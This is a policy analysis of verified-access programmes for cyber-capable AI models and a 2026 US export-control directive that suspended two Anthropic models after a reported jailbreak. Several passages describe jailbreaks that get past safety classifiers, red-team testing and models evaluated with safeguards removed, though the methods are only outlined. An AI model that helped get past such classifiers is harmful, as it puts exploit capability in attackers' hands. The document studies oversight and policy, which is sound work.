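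For a security researcher, the link between a name and a list of requests may be more sensitive than the ID itself. Someone studying a government's spyware might not want an American company to hold a record of that work. A developer could reduce this risk by having an outside body check the researcher and pass on only a confirmation, so that no single organisation held both the name and the requests. Investigators would then need both organisations' help to trace an attacker, which would slow them down but need not stop them.

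Trusted access also lets a company decide who may do certain research. OpenAI's contract allows it to demand more documents, add conditions or end access as it sees fit. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker who learned why an application failed could correct it and try again, but honest applicants also need to know what they got wrong in order to correct it.

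A bank can also close an account without much explanation, but the customer can usually go to another bank. There are only a few frontier AI companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use Persona. If a person's passport won't scan for one, it may not scan for the other.

An independent appeal would help users who are wrongly refused access. Someone outside the company could examine the evidence in confidence and order a new review, much as Bloomfield and colleagues would let scientists appeal against decisions about pathogen data. The company would still make the first decision, and its refusal would stand during the appeal, so dangerous users would stay out. The expense of running appeals would be far smaller than the harm a mistaken refusal does to a researcher whose work depends on the tool.

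### Error rates and waiting times

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many honest applicants it rejects, how many malicious ones it admits, or how long a typical decision takes. OpenAI says only, on its help pages, that the verification itself may be quick and that final access depends on a broader review.

Users' complaints show some of the ways the process fails. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug-bounty hunter, reports that the identity check kept failing and restarting. Another user replied that it had worked on an iPhone but caused trouble on Windows and Android. In *Cyber authentication failure*, a user passed Persona's check, but OpenAI's page did not register it. A reply quotes OpenAI's guidance that most people finish in a few minutes.

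A third complaint, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, comes from someone who had been a member since April. The member's work email was not eligible for the new login protection, so OpenAI's support staff suggested opening a personal account. The new account passed the identity check, but OpenAI then declared it unverified or ineligible, even though the person and their work had not changed.

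People who get through without trouble seldom post about it, so these stories can't show how common the failures are. OpenAI has admitted to one larger fault, a technical error in its verification process. It corrected the error, removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected, and told their owners to apply again with no guarantee of approval. It apologised but did not say how many people were affected or whether the faulty process had let in anyone dangerous.

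The companies could publish some of the missing figures without helping attackers, such as the number of applications, the share approved, the median wait and the share of rejections later reversed. These would show how the programmes treat honest applicants. Missed attackers are harder to count because they look like ordinary customers. Developers already hire red teams to attack their classifiers, and they could also hire testers to apply with false identities and invented companies, then give the results to government evaluators. Until someone runs such tests, the claim that trusted access keeps dangerous people out rests mostly on how the checks are designed.

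## When governments decide who gets access

OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted access programs under their own rules. In June 2026, the US government began making some of the decisions about who gets access. Within a month, it announced a voluntary review of new models, ordered one company to cut off foreign users, and asked another to limit its newest model to approved customers.

### The events of June 2026

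President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of "covered frontier models", which can last up to 30 days. Developers would be able to ask whether a model qualified. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence or permit for releasing models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, before the review existed. It had already worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

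On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the letter the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

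The letter gave no details of the danger. The fullest account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, whose statements appear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak of Fable 5 that amounted to a working "cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

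Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It obeyed the order but argued that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, agreed with Anthropic about the evidence. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He added that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the action had a factual basis.

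This objection is about marginal risk, and the public evidence supports it. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's weaker models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. But Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and officials could reasonably have worried that a person who had got past the classifiers to find an easy flaw might learn to get past them to exploit a hard one. That would justify a short pause for testing, but the government did not publicly make this argument.

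On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but relied on vetting its users, so a jailbreak of the public version mattered less.

The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. ABC News reported that about 20 customers were approved and that OpenAI had not named them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) rates the model below the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some parts of an exploit, but did not produce a complete one by itself. OpenAI objected to this kind of government process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

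Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). By then Anthropic had trained its stricter classifier. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

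### What has happened to the review since

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. CAISI had evaluated the model, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) argues that a government-curated customer list went beyond the voluntary review in the June order.

The order did let developers choose trusted partners together with the government, so the list was not a complete departure from it. But it is unclear how voluntary the arrangement was. OpenAI received the request while its main rival's best models were offline by government order. Companies also have a strong reason to volunteer. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's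 process, according to S&P Global (2026).

Officials presented the review framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. But it could publish the deadlines, the grounds for asking a company to wait, and the process for challenging a decision without revealing any test.

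The White House plan for vetting AI models would exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). The exemption would spare small developers some paperwork, but a review before release is most useful for open weights. In June, the government showed that it could have a hosted model switched off within hours, which it could not have done with a model people had already downloaded.

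By October, Conner was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The latest step came on 3 December, when the leaders of a White House AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals in a separate, nonbinding accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) mentions one, that companies should hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Auditors would reduce the problem of developers judging their own products, but by less if each developer can choose a lenient auditor.

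### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that such a letter, unlike an ordinary licence decision, does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law authorizes the directive. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but barred foreigners of every nationality. The directive also relied on the US "deemed export" rule, under which controlled technology "released" to a foreigner in the United States counts as exported to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights probably counts as a release, but people who use Fable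 5 only send questions and receive answers, without ever seeing the weights.

Commerce might reply that a foreign company could copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with working out a program's source code from its object code (the compiled program). An engineer can do that with a lot of work, yet the rules do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce has also said that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

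Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal authority more plausible. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might be covered. That would justify blocking such answers, but a ban on the whole model would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

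A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not settle the question until the government sends another such letter.

### What each legal instrument requires

Export controls are only one way for a government to restrict a model. The options differ in what has to be proved and who has to prove it. The last column of the table shows how each would apply to a narrow jailbreak like the one Amazon found.

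| Instrument | Main test | Who decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Would foreign access to a controlled item threaten national security? | Commerce Department | Foreign users lose access at once |
| US pre-release review | Does the model's hacking ability pass a classified threshold? | Director of the National Security Agency | Testers may find the jailbreak early, but can only ask for a fix |
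| Licensing | Has the developer shown that the model is safe enough? | A regulator | The model stays off the market until the regulator is satisfied |
| EU AI Act | Does the model pose systemic risks, and has the developer reduced them? | European Commission | The developer must deal with the risk, and the Commission may step in |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Has the government shown an imminent catastrophic risk? | A court | The model probably stays available |

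Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does. It is the best protection against publishing dangerous weights by mistake, but it also delays harmless models. If open-weight models are four months behind and their developers don't slow down, even a 30-day review takes away about a quarter of the defenders' head start. The order makes this worse by placing the review before the release to trusted partners, many of whom are defenders.

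The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't normally require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm, such as to public health, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. Developers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or recall a model.

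Training compute is easy to count, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a small model trained on virus data might be riskier than a large one that writes advertisements. The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold, but this helps only if it notices those models.

Anthropic's preferred test is much harder for a government to meet. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main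 one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A court would have protected Anthropic well in June. The government would have had to produce its evidence, and the company could have shown the judge that weaker models did the same thing. The imminence test works badly for biology, because a terrorist might need a year to turn a model's advice into a virus. The catastrophe would not be imminent on the day of release, and by the time it was imminent, a court could no longer block access if the developer had published the weights.

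The bill also seems narrower than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed two days before the directive. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes his call for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Rozenshtein quotes him as wanting the government to be able to block models that outside assessment found to pose "unacceptable risks", which can include risks that are far from imminent.

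Another proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents, according to Lieu's office. Anthropic showed in June that it already had the ability the first bill would require. The reporting bill would add more, because the June dispute began with a report that officials and the company described quite differently.

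On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) says they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about danger to humanity. Not building the models is the most restrictive option, and the nonprofits are seeking it under laws that legislators wrote for very different disputes.

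### Was the June directive extraordinary?

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue for resilience because of the drawbacks of the alternatives. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they list three features of an extraordinary intervention. It acts on harm that people anticipate but nobody has demonstrated. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. They treat these features as matters of degree and think an intervention that has more of them needs a stronger justification.

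They wrote before the directive was issued, but the directive has all three marks. It was precautionary, because nobody had publicly linked the jailbreak to an attack. Still, a demonstrated jailbreak is better evidence than a vague fear, and if Sacks is right that officials first asked for a fix, the government had tried a milder step. By Anthropic's account, the directive was much more abrupt.

The second mark is the clearest. The order targeted the misuse of one technique but took the model away from every customer, including Americans whom Commerce had not meant to restrict. It also barred some of the researchers who might have helped repair the safeguards.

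On the third, Congress had given Commerce the power to control exports, but the department used it through a private letter to one company, without review by other departments. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through such letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability, which is hard to explain if the danger came from that ability.

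The request to OpenAI was milder because it delayed a product the public did not yet have and lasted less than two weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a fairly modest step that can give defenders time to prepare. They worry more about what such measures could lead to, and ask supporters to say in advance whether they would also restrict open weights, require approval for every model, or limit the movement of researchers.

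The best historical example for opponents of government control is encryption. The US government once used export controls against encryption software, fearing that it would help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison is useful because both cases involve export controls. But encryption mainly protects information, while a model that writes exploits can be used to protect a network or break into one, so the government has a better reason to control it.

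### The case for state authority

The main argument for letting governments intervene is that companies profit from a release while the public bears most of the risk. In an invented example, a company would gain $600 million by releasing a model now, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that someone uses it to start a pandemic costing $2 trillion. The expected damage is $2 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so if it is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is at most $500 million. The release is profitable for its shareholders even if it leaves everyone else worse off.

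The benefits to users belong in the calculation too, and they may well exceed $2 billion, but the company would want to release the model even if they didn't. A government can also impose the same rule on every developer, which would answer Anthropic's objection to stopping alone, at least within one country.

War on the Rocks also argues that without a standing public institution to check the evidence, officials end up deciding public questions based on companies' unvalidated claims. The report that alarmed officials in June came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. The tests that contradicted it came from Anthropic. Neither company was neutral, though both may have been honest.

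The United States already has the beginnings of such an institution. In May, CAISI announced new testing agreements with developers, who often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026). Kessler said the government assesses frontier models itself and named CAISI as the body responsible. If CAISI had published even a short summary of its findings on Fable 5 in the first week, outsiders could have judged whether the order was reasonable. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later described both the old and the new safeguards as extraordinarily strong, which makes the original decision harder to understand.

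Officials have an incentive to delay approval, because one who approves a model that causes a disaster will probably lose their job, while nobody may notice if a delay makes a medicine arrive a month late. Politics can also interfere with their decisions. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic before the order, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated.

These reasons support limiting the power but don't show that the state should have none. Congress could let officials suspend a model at once but make the suspension lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. That would give the government time to investigate a frightening report. Under this rule, Fable 5 would have come back more than a week earlier, unless officials had better evidence than they have shown. For open weights, the decision would have to come before publication.

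### Effects on other countries

Businesses outside the United States lost Fable 5 overnight because of a decision their governments had no say in. In *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, Kohli (2026) takes this as proof that India needs advanced AI of its own. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) argues that Europeans should not read the decision as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, since it may have reflected a real security concern or been a disproportionate response.

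Christakis is probably right about the motive, given that the order also cut off Americans. But losing access would be just as disruptive for a hospital in Lyon that has built its records system around an American model, whatever the motive. Allies also waited longer to regain access. When Commerce lifted the controls, only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

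If more countries respond by building their own frontier models, they will be less exposed to decisions in Washington. More developers will also be able to release a dangerous model, which worsens the unilateralist's curse. An agreement guaranteeing allies notice and continued access for hospitals and utilities would be far cheaper than building new models, but it would depend on the US government keeping its word.

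On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had finished testing them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

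The loss seems to have been temporary. The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help. But testing is most useful before a model is released, while the developer can still change or delay it. A second team of testers may also notice what the first one missed, as the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 suggests.

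The policy could also conflict with European law. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model and ask its developer for access. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the Commission could ask a company to hand over a model for testing while the US government asks it to wait.
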